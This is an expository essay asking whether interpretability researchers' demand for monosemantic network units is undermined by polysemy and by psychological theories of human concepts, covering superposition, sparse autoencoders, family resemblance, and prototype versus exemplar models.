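# Do human concepts have single meanings? Polysemy and theories of concepts as a test of the demand for monosemantic network units

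## What a single-meaning unit is and what it is compared with

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by studying the calculations inside it. Nobody can understand a whole network at once, so researchers look for parts they can understand one at a time. Ideally, each part is monosemantic, meaning that it stands for exactly one thing. A part that responds to several things with no apparent connection is polysemantic, and much of the field's effort has gone into breaking polysemantic parts down into monosemantic ones. Critics reply that people would fail the same test, since human words have several senses and human concepts have vague boundaries. Whether this reply works depends on exactly what is being compared.

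### A neuron for cats and cars

A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers. In a typical network, an artificial neuron takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight set during training, adds up the results and passes the total on if it is above zero. The number it passes on is called its activation, which varies with the input. Researchers say the neuron fires when its activation is large. A unit is any part of a network that someone singles out for interpretation, which can be a single neuron in the simplest case or a particular mixture of neurons.

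The standard example of a polysemantic unit comes from InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes many neurons in this network that have an obvious subject, such as curves of a certain orientation or the heads of dogs. One neuron, however, fires for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Feature visualization can test whether these pictures share something that a person overlooks, such as a resemblance between headlights and eyes. A computer repeatedly alters an image to increase one neuron's activation, so whatever appears in the image is there because it makes the neuron fire. For this neuron, the method produced eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no common trait.

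Neurons like this spoil the explanation of everything they connect to. If a cat neuron feeds a pet neuron, the connection between them makes sense. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, a single connection stands for 25 pairings, and nobody can consider them one by one. Olah and colleagues hoped to "unfold" such networks into what they called pure features, so that the one neuron would give way to two units, one firing for cats and the other for cars. (Or to three? Cat legs and cat faces don't look much alike either. What counts as one thing is already unclear in the field's favourite example.)

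### Superposition

The leading explanation for why training would produce such a neuron is superposition, which means that the network stores more properties of its input than it has neurons. The activations of a layer with *n* neurons are a point in a space of *n* dimensions. A network can represent a property, such as the presence of a car, by a direction in that space, and the direction need not run along any one neuron's axis. Only *n* directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but the number that can be almost perpendicular grows exponentially with *n*. The layer can therefore represent far more properties than it has neurons. The properties interfere with one another somewhat, but this does little harm when they seldom occur together.

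Olah and colleagues found a case of this in InceptionV1. One layer contains a clean car detector, and the next layer spreads the car signal over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Later layers can still separate the two signals as long as cars and dogs rarely appear in the same photograph. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reproduced the effect in networks small enough to understand completely. One network had to represent five properties of unequal importance in two dimensions. It kept only the two most important when the properties were present most of the time. Networks trained on rarer properties stored additional ones in overlapping directions.

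Researchers observe polysemantic neurons, and superposition is a theory of where they come from. If a network holds more properties than it has neurons, some neurons have to represent more than one, so superposition leads to polysemantic neurons. But polysemantic neurons can also occur without superposition, so finding them doesn't show that a network is using it.

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) uses an imaginary neuron that is either on or off to show that polysemanticity can arise without superposition. Suppose a text contains four equally common cues, A, B, C and D, never two at once, and each has its own correct next word. The penalty is ln *k* when the network spreads its guess evenly over *k* words. If the neuron fires only for A, the network gets A right and guesses among three words the rest of the time, for an average penalty of ¾ ln 3, about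 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the network always guesses between two words, and the penalty is ln 2, about 0.69. The polysemantic neuron therefore gives the lower penalty. The researchers also trained real models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and still got polysemantic neurons.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, still classifies superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. It also cites work in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

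### Splitting neurons with a sparse autoencoder

If superposition is the cause, clean units may already exist in the network as directions, and the task is to find them. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns a layer's activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the original activations from the few that are not:

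**x** ≈ **b** + Σ *f*ᵢ(**x**) **d**ᵢ

Here **x** is the list of activations, **b** is a constant, each **d**ᵢ is a fixed direction, and *f*ᵢ(**x**) is the strength with which direction *i* is active on this input. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the total size of the *f*ᵢ. The penalty keeps most of the *f*ᵢ at zero. Researchers use "feature" both for each unit *i* and for the property of the input, such as Arabic script, that the unit seems to track.

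*Towards Monosemanticity*, from the AI company Anthropic, made the method famous. Bricken and colleagues studied a language model with one standard layer of 512 neurons. The neurons responded to unrelated kinds of text. One fired for academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and the requests that browsers send to web servers. The team trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion samples of the layer's activations, and focused on a set of 4,096 features.

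One feature in that set fires for Arabic script. Such text makes up 0.13% of the tokens (the word fragments that the model reads) in the training data, but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. No neuron was specific to Arabic script, and the closest one fired for a mix of non-English languages. When the researchers held a feature at a high value, the model's output shifted toward the kind of text that the feature fires for.

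Bricken and colleagues admit that they hand-picked the Arabic feature, so one of them also scored 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which, using examples from the whole range of activation and not just the strongest cases. The median score for neurons was 0, meaning the rater could not even guess what the neuron stood for. The median for features was 12, on a scale where anything above 8 seemed quite interpretable. A single rater from the team itself is weak evidence, though automated scoring by a language model gave a similar result. The team did not believe its features were completely monosemantic, since weak activations may include unrelated content. The 4,096 features also recovered only 79% of the layer's contribution to the model's predictions.

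That was a very small model, and researchers have since extracted millions of features from much larger ones. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues call something a feature only if its activation predicts the presence of some concept and changing it changes the model's behaviour accordingly. They also report that two autoencoders trained from different random starting points often share fewer than half their features. The features also depend on the autoencoder's size. As an autoencoder grows, a single "bank" feature may split into one for investment banks and one for river banks, which is the desired result, or into detectors for the bare word in any context, which are less useful. Bricken and colleagues had already found an extreme case, a set with over a hundred features that responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts.

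*Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026), another survey, defines monosemanticity as each neuron corresponding to a single concept. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, identifies five tests in use: the unit fires on a coherent set of inputs, it reliably detects a particular concept, a short description covers it, it plays one causal role, or nobody can split it further. A unit can pass one test and fail another. The paper's own definition requires that the unit match a single variable that matters causally in the model's computation, and that splitting it further not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail.

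Researchers often use weaker tests than that. In the common automated procedure, a language model writes a description of a unit, and the unit's score depends on how well the description predicts its firing. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) points out that a unit with five unrelated triggers can score as well as a unit with one if the description lists all five. A good score therefore shows that the unit can be described but doesn't show that it has a single meaning.

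### Words, senses, concepts and brain cells

People who compare network units with the human mind tend to conflate words, senses, concepts and brain cells. A word is a form in a public language, such as "chicken". A sense is one of a word's meanings, and "chicken" has at least two, the bird and the meat. A concept is the mental representation a person uses to sort and think about a kind of thing. It is distinct from the word, because someone can tell chickens from ducks without knowing what either is called. A brain cell fires more for some sights and sounds than for others.

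The word "concept" needs care because several disciplines use it. Bach's encyclopedia entry *Ambiguity* (1998) says the related word "idea" can mean either a mental representation in one person's head or an abstract concept that many people can share. Two people can therefore share the abstract idea of a unicorn while each has their own mental representation of it. Interpretability researchers mean something looser than a mental representation. Barez and colleagues define a concept as any distinct, reusable piece of information that someone could identify across contexts, even if people have no name for it. In their example, a reader needs the sentence to know what the word "bank" refers to, but the concept of a financial institution stays much the same from one sentence to the next.

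Neuroscientists have long known of brain cells that respond to mixtures of things. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) notes that neuroscientists call this mixed selectivity. A finding about one of the four does not necessarily carry over to the others. For example, the word "chicken" has two senses, but this does not establish whether a person has one chicken concept or two, or whether any single cell fires for both the bird and the roast.

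### Polysemy and homonymy

Neural network research borrowed its term for multiple meanings from linguistics, and the term does not quite fit. Falkum and Vicente's *Polysemy* gives a widely cited definition of polysemy as one word form with two or more related senses. For example, one can draw a line, read a line and wait in a line. In homonymy, one form has unrelated meanings, like "coach" for a bus and for a sports instructor, or "bank" for the side of a river and for a business that lends money. *Polysemy versus homonymy* describes the classical view, on which a polysemous word is a single word with several meanings, while a homonymous form is a separate word for each meaning. This view distinguishes the two by whether the meanings go back to one source or to more.

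A word can also apply to different sorts of things and still have only one sense. LibreTexts' *Lexical ambiguity* gives the example of "cousin", which has one general sense that covers both men and women. InceptionV1 has a somewhat similar unit, a neuron that fires for dog heads whether they face left or right.

Researchers call the neuron for cat faces and car fronts polysemantic because it responds to unrelated things. A linguist would call this homonymy. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), a study of neurons in language models, uses a separate term, "faceted", for a neuron that responds to related things, such as knives, forks and spoons. This is closer to what linguists mean by polysemy, but it may not be polysemy either, since "cutlery" covers all three in a single sense. This difference in terminology affects which facts about human language are relevant to networks.

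Neither discipline can draw these distinctions sharply. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* calls its definition subjective, because nobody has specified what it takes for contents to share a meaning. A forum post titled *polysemanticity is a misnomer* describes a neuron in the language model GPT-2 XL that fires for erotic stories and for cooking instructions, which could be unrelated or could both be about pleasure. In linguistics, Liu (2025), in *Polysemy and Philosophy*, finds polysemy hard to define precisely, and *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) treats polysemy and homonymy as two ends of a continuum, with no criterion that consistently tells them apart.

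The question is whether it makes sense to demand that each unit in a neural network have one meaning if nothing in human thought meets that demand. Part of the question is factual. It asks whether human words, senses, concepts or brain cells have single meanings and, if only some do, which of them should be compared with a network unit. The rest is about standards, namely whether people's failure to meet the demand would be a reason to stop making it of networks.

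## The objection that people fail the same test

### Is "dog" a simple concept?

In *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith (2024) criticised the search for single-meaning units. Smith worked on Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, and sparse autoencoders were a fairly large part of the job, but the essay gives only Smith's own views.

Smith criticizes a picture that combines two assumptions. The first is that a network represents all its information as directions in its activation space. The second, which Smith calls the monosemanticity assumption, is that each direction stands for something a person can understand on its own. If both were true, a long enough list of features would describe the network completely. Safety researchers had proposed checking such a list for anything dangerous. Smith suspected that few people would defend this picture if it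 were spelled out, but thought researchers assumed it in their methods. For example, they often judge a feature by reading the inputs that activate it, which makes sense only if they can understand the feature in isolation.

It is hard to decide which concepts count as simple. Dogs, the Golden Gate Bridge and Arabic all look like good candidates, but is "dog" a simple concept or a compound of all the breeds? If "dog" and "greyhound" are both simple, is one simpler than the other? Should a network have a separate feature for greyhounds, or treat them as a variation on dogs? Smith also asks whether English has any monosemantic words, and leaves the question open. And if nobody expects every feature of a human mind (or an insect's) to map onto a simple concept, why expect it of a model?

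Smith cites no psychology for this claim. The nearest thing to support is a remark by the computer scientist Richard Sutton that the contents of minds are hopelessly complex, which he based on the history of AI, not on research into minds. The comparison therefore depends on evidence from other sources about how human concepts work.

Smith also draws on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who linked the meaning of a word to its use. For Smith, the meaning of a feature is its use in the network, which need not be the same everywhere. Smith studied how small language models handle relative clauses, as in "the dogs that the man walks are tired", where the verb has to agree with "dogs" and not with "man". In that sentence, several features seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural. But the examples that most strongly activated these features across the whole dataset suggested something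 more specific. Someone who labelled the features from those examples would have missed what they did in the sentence about the dogs.

A unit can also have a definite role and still correspond to nothing in the text. Many computer programs contain a counter that tracks how often a step has run. If a network had a unit like that, nobody would recognise it from the inputs that activate it. A label such as "Arabic" also leaves out much of what a unit does, since it fits both a unit that only recognises the alphabet and one that is sensitive to grammar.

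Smith does not conclude that the term "monosemantic" is useless. One direction can clearly be more monosemantic than a particular neuron, and a model may well have a simple representation of an everyday concept like "dog". This concession matters because much of the evidence in *Towards Monosemanticity* was comparative, with the rater finding features easier to interpret than neurons. Smith also thinks the objection matters less to a researcher looking for an example of worrying behaviour, who needs only one clear unit, than to one trying to guarantee safety from a complete list of units, who needs every unit to be clear and none to be missing.

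### One kind of gate or two

*Polysemanticity is a misnomer*, the forum post with the neuron for erotic stories and cooking instructions, turns from the network to the person interpreting it. English has no word for *tarouf*, an Iranian code of politeness, so an English speaker has to explain it with several other words. Would a Persian speaker then think that each of those words was polysemantic? Similarly, a culture might have one concept for gates that people walk through and another for gates that vehicles drive through. Someone from that culture might think the English word "gate" had two meanings, while an English speaker sees one.

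The post's author browsed the neurons of GPT-2 XL and seldom found one that combined truly unrelated things. Most seemed to have a single, rather abstract theme, such as the closing remarks of a sales email or fears about 5G. The author suggests thinking of neurons as a palette of primary ideas, which the network mixes to produce more specific ones. "Klezmer" might be a mixture of traditional music, Jewish culture and something like a clarinet. On this view, neurons look polysemantic because the network's basic ideas differ from those people have words for.

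This is almost the reverse of Smith's argument, since Smith doubts that units have single meanings, while the post suggests that many do and that observers fail to see them. But a vague enough theme will unite almost anything. *Shiva's Right Foot's Shortform*, an earlier note on the same neuron, described it as polysemantic, as a sign of one general hedonistic concept, and as held together mainly by the word "cream". The strongest examples were mostly recipes, and the erotic passages appeared only further down the list, so a reader who stopped early would have counted one meaning without needing a theme. The palette also does little to explain the neuron that fires for cat faces and car fronts, unless someone can say what primary idea they share.

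"Gate", like "cousin", seems to have one general sense that covers several sorts of thing, so it is not a clear case of polysemy in English. The example shows that languages categorize things differently, but an English word can be broad and still have one sense.

### The argument in steps

The objection begins with three steps:

1. Researchers want units that each stand for one thing, and they try to take apart any unit that stands for several.
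2. Many human words have several senses, and people can split or merge their concepts in many ways.
3. Human words and concepts would therefore fail the test that researchers set for network units.

Psychologists and linguists can check the second step. But even if it is true, nothing yet follows about networks. The argument needs a fourth step, and critics can choose among three:

- **Unfair:** nobody should hold a network to a standard that people do not meet.
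- **Unrealistic:** a system that learns from human language should not be expected to be tidier than its source.
- **Undefined:** nothing fixes what counts as one meaning, in people or in networks, so the demand has no definite content.

The charge of unfairness holds only if whatever fails the test in people is the counterpart of a network unit, and it is not obvious that a word or a concept is. Researchers also mostly want monosemantic units because they are easier to understand, not as a way to grade networks, so fairness is probably irrelevant. The question about human minds concerns what anyone should expect to find in a model. That is closer to the charge that the demand is unrealistic than to the charge that it is unfair, which Smith does not make.

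A critic also cannot easily argue both that the test is unfair because people fail it too and that nothing determines what counts as one meaning. If the second claim is true, nobody can show that people fail the test.

### Would a network inherit human untidiness?

The demand is unrealistic only if the untidiness of human language carries over into a network's units, and there is reason to doubt that it does. A language model learns from text in which "bank" has two senses, but different words follow a bank that lends money and a bank beside a river. Because the model has to predict those words, training rewards it for telling the two senses apart.

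The field's standard example, an InceptionV1 neuron that responds to both cat faces and car fronts, doesn't seem to come from language either. The network learned from labelled photographs, and no ordinary English word covers both. If superposition explains the neuron, the cause is a shortage of neurons, not confusion in the human categories. Vague boundaries support the critic's objection better. If people disagree about where a category ends, their text will contain the disagreement, and a network that predicts the text well may need to represent it.

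This version also assumes that networks learn human concepts, which Freiesleben (2023) questions in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*. According to Freiesleben, many machine learning researchers believe that networks perform well, that they do so by learning human concepts, and that they store those concepts in single units. Freiesleben finds strong evidence for the first belief, mixed evidence for the second and very weak evidence for the third.

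Freiesleben calls a concept human if at least one person uses it and can communicate about it. A network can do the same task with or without such concepts, Freiesleben argues. To sort sweaters from shoes, it could look for shoelaces, which are a human concept. It could also use a fine texture that is typical of sweaters but that people ignore, or a background colour that happens to be common in the training pictures.

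Networks seem to learn some human concepts. Researchers can find a direction in a network's activations that separates pictures with a concept from pictures without it, and moving the activations along that direction changes the network's classifications. Engineers also routinely reuse parts of a trained network for new tasks, which would not work if it had learned only accidents of its first dataset. But noise too faint for a person to notice can make a network classify a panda as a gibbon, which would not happen if the network relied on all and only the concepts that people use. Freiesleben concludes that networks probably learn a mixture of human and non-human concepts, and speculates that the useful concepts people lack outnumber the ones they have.

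If this is right, critics of the demand have a different reason for their conclusion. Units may fail to match human concepts because the network learned other ways to do the task, whether or not human concepts have single meanings. A unit could also have one meaning that the observer doesn't know. A comment under *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes a hypothetical researcher with little knowledge of thermodynamics who examines a direction that tracks the entropy of a physical system. To this researcher, the direction could look like a jumble even though it tracks a single quantity.

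Freiesleben sets two conditions for storage in a single unit. A part of a network represents a concept if it is active when the concept is present, and if removing or altering it changes the concept's role in the network's predictions. The neuron for cats and cars has not clearly met either condition. The images a computer generates for it vary with the starting point and settings, people tend to see familiar things in such images, and the images cannot show whether the network would get worse at recognising cats without the neuron. Freiesleben therefore doubts that the neuron has any meaning, let alone several.

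In a more systematic study in 2017, Bau and colleagues compared the image regions that activate a unit with the regions where people had marked a concept. They scored each match by dividing the area the two regions share by the total area they cover. They counted a unit as a detector at a score of just 4%, and even the best examples Freiesleben found in the study scored only about 30%. In one network, up to 37 units matched "airplane". In follow-up work, removing units lowered performance on the affected class by about 8% on average, though by 50% in one extreme case.

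These results count against single neurons in image classifiers, but they are weaker evidence about the directions that sparse autoencoders find. Barez and colleagues include much the same two conditions as Freiesleben in their definition of a feature, and some features from language models have met them at least roughly. Freiesleben holds that anyone who shows a network with units that meet both conditions will have made the case.

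### What fixes the number of meanings?

The charge that the demand for monosemantic units is undefined holds only if nothing, including the network's own computation, determines whether a unit has one meaning or several. Showing that every human concept has a single meaning would therefore not refute it.

*Or, partly against discussion about generic “features” in mechanistic interpretability*, another forum post, gives an example in which all the facts are known. A network names objects that are red or blue and shaped like eggs or cubes. One layer represents colour and shape, and the next uses them to choose the name. The obvious count of features in the first layer is two, but someone could also count four, one for each kind of object, or twenty, if there are twenty test pictures and each is treated as its own case. All three descriptions fit what the network does on those pictures, and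 a sparse autoencoder might move from two to four to twenty as it grows. Smith makes a similar point with three colours and three shapes, where a network with six features could lead to an autoencoder with nine, one for each combination.

The field's definitions leave open when two concepts are distinct. Barez and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic if two distinct concepts each activate it strongly and changing those activations affects behaviour related to both. Their definition of a concept provides no rule for telling concepts apart, and they accept that a label such as "borzoi detector" may reflect a subjective human choice. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* calls for scores that penalise a unit for representing more than one concept, but calculating such a score requires first deciding what counts as one concept.

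*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* gives a partial answer by tying a unit's meaning to one causal variable at a chosen level of detail. If the next layer uses colour and shape separately, that is a reason to prefer two features to twenty. Someone still has to choose the level, but that does not make every answer equally good. A unit for red cubes might stand for one thing or two, depending on the level, but it is hard to think of a useful level at which a cat's face and the front of a car are the same thing. This makes Smith's concession easier to understand, because the boundary can be unclear even though some units are plainly further from it than others.

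Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, go further and question whether a network has one correct division into parts. When a larger autoencoder splits a feature in two, researchers often treat this as a problem because they assume only one result can be right. Biologists can treat the firing of a nerve cell as a single event or explain it by the opening and closing of channels in the cell's membrane, without taking either description as the only true one. Williams and colleagues would judge a division by how well it helps people understand, predict and change what the network does. On that view, the right number of meanings can depend on the purpose.

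They also use philosophical terms to separate the two uses of "feature", calling the part of the network the vehicle and what it represents the content. A monosemantic unit is a vehicle with one content, so whether a unit is monosemantic depends on what gives a vehicle its content. An internal state might represent cats, rather than dogs or cat-shaped things, because of the inputs that activate it, the behaviour it leads to, the examples in training or its relations to other internal states. Smith's appeal to use is one answer among several, and different answers may give the same unit different numbers of meanings.

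Williams and colleagues want interpretability researchers and philosophers to work on such questions together, through joint supervision of students, shared workshops and philosophers in residence at laboratories. Their main evidence that this can help is research on whether language models can introspect. Early studies measured only the accuracy of models' reports about themselves. Philosophers objected that a model might infer the right answers from what it had learned about similar systems. A later experiment therefore tested whether a model could predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained on the first one's outputs. The equivalent contribution for monosemanticity would be an account of content precise enough that two people examining the same unit would count the same number of meanings.

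## Family resemblance, prototypes and exemplars

The objection from human concepts depends on a claim about people, for which Smith cited no psychology. Psychologists have studied how people sort things into categories since the 1950s, and most now reject the idea that an everyday concept is a definition. A concept might have no definition and still have only one meaning, so rejecting definitions does not prove that human concepts lack single meanings. Whether an experiment supports the objection depends on what it measured.

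### Concepts as definitions

According to the classical theory, a concept is a definition, a set of conditions that everything in the category meets and nothing else does. The stock example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) is "bachelor", whose conditions are being a man and being unmarried. Hampton (2024), in *Varieties of Natural Concepts*, gives an example from serving on a London jury. To convict someone of receiving stolen goods, the jurors had to be sure that the accused had possessed the property, that it was already stolen, and that the accused knew it was stolen.

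A concept like this comes close to the ideal of a monosemantic unit, since one test settles every case. The theory also uses a single definition to explain how people learn a concept (by assembling the conditions), how they apply it (by checking them) and what it refers to (whatever meets them).

Hardly anyone has managed to define an everyday concept. Philosophers long defined knowledge as justified true belief. Edmund Gettier challenged that definition in 1963, and dozens of papers later they still have not agreed on a replacement. More ordinary words are no easier to define. Hampton interviewed people in depth about eight category words and found that only half the words had features that every member needed. The interviewees could not identify those features.

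### Wittgenstein on games

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein argued that a word can work well without a definition. In section 65, he says that the many forms of language have no one thing in common that makes them all language. In section 66, he asks what board games, card games, ball games and the Olympic Games share, and tells readers to look rather than assume that there must be something. Many games have a winner, but a child who throws a ball at a wall and catches it is playing a game without one.

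When people look, they find a network of overlapping similarities. In section 67, which McGinn quotes in *Against Family Resemblance*, Wittgenstein compares these similarities to the build, eye colour, gait and temperament that recur among the members of a family. No trait has to appear in every relative. Similarly, a thread holds together because many fibres overlap, even if no fibre runs its whole length.

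In section 68, an imagined opponent replies that "number" can be defined as the sum of the cardinal numbers, the rational numbers, the real numbers and so on, and "game" as the sum of the various kinds of game. Wittgenstein answers that someone could draw such a boundary, but nobody has, and its absence never troubled anyone who used the word. In section 71, the opponent asks whether a concept with blurred edges is a concept at all. Wittgenstein replies by asking whether a blurred photograph is a picture of a person, and whether it is senseless to tell someone to stand "roughly there".

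Section 68 bears most directly on networks. Researchers describe the cat-and-car neuron by listing the things it fires for. Wittgenstein rejects his opponent's attempt to analyse "game" as a list too. Someone who has the concept can recognise a game that is on nobody's list, as people did when video games appeared in the 1970s. On this account "game" has one open-ended meaning rather than a dozen separate ones, so the passage supports the claim that concepts lack definitions but not the claim that they have several meanings.

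Psychologists eagerly adopted the idea. Laurence and Margolis (1999), in *Concepts and Cognitive Science*, count such borrowing from philosophy among the successes of their field, but Ramscar and Hahn (1998), in *What Family Resemblances Are Not*, think psychologists made the idea less radical. Their main target is the linguist George Lakoff, who read Wittgenstein as saying that family resemblances are what make games a category. Ramscar and Hahn point out that Wittgenstein mocks this kind of statement as playing with words, like insisting that something does run through the whole thread, namely the continuous overlapping of the fibres. Lakoff also took Wittgenstein to mean that people can move the boundary of a concept, when his point was that there is no boundary.

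On this reading, Wittgenstein offered no theory of categories. Ramscar goes further in *Wittgenstein and the representation of psychological categories*, saying that Wittgenstein considered a family resemblance theory and rejected it as empty. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch did have a theory. *Family resemblance and semantics* (History and Philosophy of the Language Sciences, 2015) notes that it included prototypical members and a hierarchy of categories, neither of which was in Wittgenstein's remarks.

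A critic of monosemantic units therefore can't cite Wittgenstein and Rosch as if they agreed. As Ramscar and Hahn read him, Wittgenstein doubts that any stored pattern could explain how people use a word. Rosch described a kind of structure that researchers could measure and that a network unit might well match.

### Counting family resemblances

Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, set out to measure the family resemblance that Wittgenstein had described. They chose six common categories (furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing) and 20 members of each, from obvious ones such as a chair to doubtful ones such as a telephone. They gave each of 400 psychology students six of the 120 items and 90 seconds per item to write down its attributes, so that 20 students described each item. Two judges then removed plainly false attributes. If an attribute listed for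 one item was also plainly true of another, they credited it to both.

Each attribute received a weight equal to the number of items in the category that had it, from 1 to 20. An item's family resemblance score was the sum of the weights of its attributes:

R(*x*) = Σ *n*ₐ, over every attribute *a* of item *x*

For example, if ten of the furniture items had legs, "has legs" would add ten points to the score of each of those ten. A high score means an item shares many attributes with many other members of the category.

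Other students had already rated how well each item fitted their idea of the category. In all six categories, they tended to rate items with higher family resemblance scores as more typical, with rank correlations from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons. A second version of the score, which reduced the extra weight given to very common attributes, produced nearly the same correlations.

In four categories, all 20 members had only one attribute in common, and in two they had none. Even a common attribute, such as "you eat it" for fruit, could be useless for telling members from non-members. Yet people who heard about the experiment usually felt certain that the members had many things in common. Rosch and Mervis suggest that these people were thinking of the best examples. The five most typical vehicles shared 36 attributes, while the five least typical shared two. For fruit, the numbers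 were 16 and zero.

These results concern broad categories. In another experiment, people listed the attributes of pictures from six narrower categories (cars, trucks, aeroplanes, chairs, tables and lamps). The more typical pictures again had higher scores, but many more attributes were common to every member of a category. This is a problem for critics of the demand for monosemantic units, because "car" and "chair" are much closer than "furniture" to the examples that interpretability researchers use. If people's concepts lack common features mainly at the level of furniture and weapons, the finding does little to justify a neuron that responds to both cars and cats.

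Rosch and Mervis also tested invented categories, because a correlation between typicality and shared attributes doesn't show that one produces the other. They made groups of six letter strings in which no letter occurred in all six, but some strings shared more letters with the rest of their group than others. Thirty students learned to tell two groups apart. In one version they averaged 2.8 errors on the strings with the most overlap and 5.5 on those with the least. After practice they still recognised the high-overlap strings faster (560 milliseconds against 692) and judged them better examples. Since the experimenters had decided which strings overlapped, the overlap must have caused these differences.

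Rosch and Mervis claimed to have confirmed Wittgenstein's argument that categories don't need formal criteria. However, their method records only what people can write down in a minute and a half, so it could miss a common feature that people rely on but never think to mention. Rosch and Mervis grant that an ingenious philosopher can always invent such a feature. They also warn that their family resemblance principle describes how categories are structured, not how people mentally sort things into them.

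Family resemblance can also be too easy to find. Rosch and Mervis recall Lev Vygotsky's studies of young children, who might put a red triangle with a yellow triangle and then add a red circle because it was red. A similar chain connects cats to cars, since cats have eyes, headlights look like eyes, and cars have headlights. "Fruit" differs from such chains in how much its members overlap, at least the central ones. A defender of the cat-and-car neuron would have to show comparable overlap.

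### Even odd numbers have good examples

Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983) showed that people rate some members of a category as better examples than others even when the concept has an exact definition. By definition, 447 is exactly as odd as 3, but people rated 3 the better example of an odd number. Differences in typicality therefore do not show that a concept lacks a definition, although they had persuaded many psychologists that concepts are not definitions.

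Hampton, who has long defended the idea that concepts are prototypes, accepts the point. Crimes and British citizenship can have strict legal definitions and still have more and less typical cases. Differences in typicality are therefore no evidence for or against a concept having a strict definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the classical theory is consistent with such differences but does not explain them.

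This reply answers only half of what Rosch and Mervis found. All odd numbers share a property that no other number has, and most people can name it. For furniture, 20 students per item named no such property. The case against definitions therefore rests on decades of failure to find them, not on the ratings.

### Two rules for sorting things

If people don't apply definitions, how do they decide what belongs in a category? Psychologists have developed two main answers, and both use similarity.

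On the prototype theory, people store a summary of a category's typical features and compare new cases with it. Hampton describes a version in which something belongs to a category if it is similar enough to the summary, and more important features count for more. Early support came from a 1968 experiment in which Posner and Keele used two random dot patterns as prototypes and trained people on distorted versions of each. People could later classify the original patterns easily, even if they had never seen them.

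According to the exemplar theory, people remember individual members of a category rather than a summary, and compare new cases with all of them. Ramscar and Hahn describe the best-known model of this type, which the psychologist Robert Nosofsky published in 1986. In this model, the evidence for a category is the new case's total similarity to the category's remembered members. The probability that a person will choose the category is this total divided by the total similarity to the remembered members of all the competing categories.

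With two categories A and B, the rules are:

Prototype rule: P(A) = *s*(*x*, *p*_A) / [*s*(*x*, *p*_A) + *s*(*x*, *p*_B)]

Exemplar rule: P(A) = Σ *s*(*x*, *a*) over all remembered *a* in A / Σ *s*(*x*, *y*) over all remembered *y* in A or B

Here *x* is the new case, *p*_A and *p*_B are the two prototypes, and *s* is similarity. The rules mostly give similar answers, because something that resembles the typical member usually resembles many remembered members too. To tell the rules apart, an experimenter needs a category with an atypical member.

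Smith and Minda (1998), in *Prototypes in the Mist*, used such categories. Their items were nonsense words of six letters, with two possible letters in each position, so six digits can represent each word:

- Category A: 000000, 100000, 010000, 001000, 000010, 000001 and 111101
- Category B: 111111, 011111, 101111, 110111, 111011, 111110 and 000100

The prototypes are 000000 for category A and 111111 for category B. Most members differ from their own prototype in one position. The exceptions are 111101 in A and 000100 in B, which each resemble the other category's members.

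Suppose each mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.2, so two items that differ in *d* positions have a similarity of 0.2ᵈ. The word 111101 differs from the A prototype in five positions and from the B prototype in one, so the similarities are 0.2⁵ = 0.00032 and 0.2. Under the prototype rule, the probability of A is therefore 0.00032 / 0.20032, or about 0.002. Someone who used this rule would almost always put the word in the wrong category.

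The exemplar rule compares 111101 with all 14 words, including the memory of 111101 itself:

| Remembered words | Category | Mismatches with 111101 | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111101 | A | 0 | 1 |
| 100000, 010000, 001000, 000001 | A | 4 | 0.0016 each |
| 000000 | A | 5 | 0.00032 |
| 000010 | A | 6 | 0.000064 |
| 111111 | B | 1 | 0.2 |
| 011111, 101111, 110111, 111011, 111110 | B | 2 | 0.04 each |
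| 000100 | B | 4 | 0.0016 |

The total is about 1.007 for A and 0.402 for B, so the probability of A is 1.007 / (1.007 + 0.402), or about 0.71. Nearly all of A's total comes from one memory. For an ordinary member such as 100000, the choice of rule hardly matters, since the probability of A is 0.998 by the prototype rule and 0.97 by the exemplar rule.

If a network unit fired for exactly the words in category A, an interpretability researcher would see six similar words and one that looked nothing like them. The researcher might well call the unit polysemantic, though the experimenters would say it had learned their category correctly.

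The theories also disagree about what a concept consists of. A prototype is a single representation that covers the whole category. On the exemplar theory, a person's concept of a dog is a large collection of memories of particular dogs, none of which stands for dogs in general. The exemplar theory might encourage doubts that a network should have a single unit for dogs, but it doesn't imply that the concept has many meanings. Each memory represents just one dog, and all of them count towards deciding whether something is a dog.

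### How learners change

*A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory* (MacLellan, Singaravadivelan and colleagues, 2026) describes how 16 people learned Smith and Minda's categories. Each person sorted the 14 words 40 times, making 560 decisions, and was told after each one whether it was right. On average, people classified the ordinary words correctly from the start but put the exceptions in the wrong category. Their performance on the exceptions did not change for the first three tenths of the training, but then it began to improve, and from about halfway they classified the exceptions correctly.

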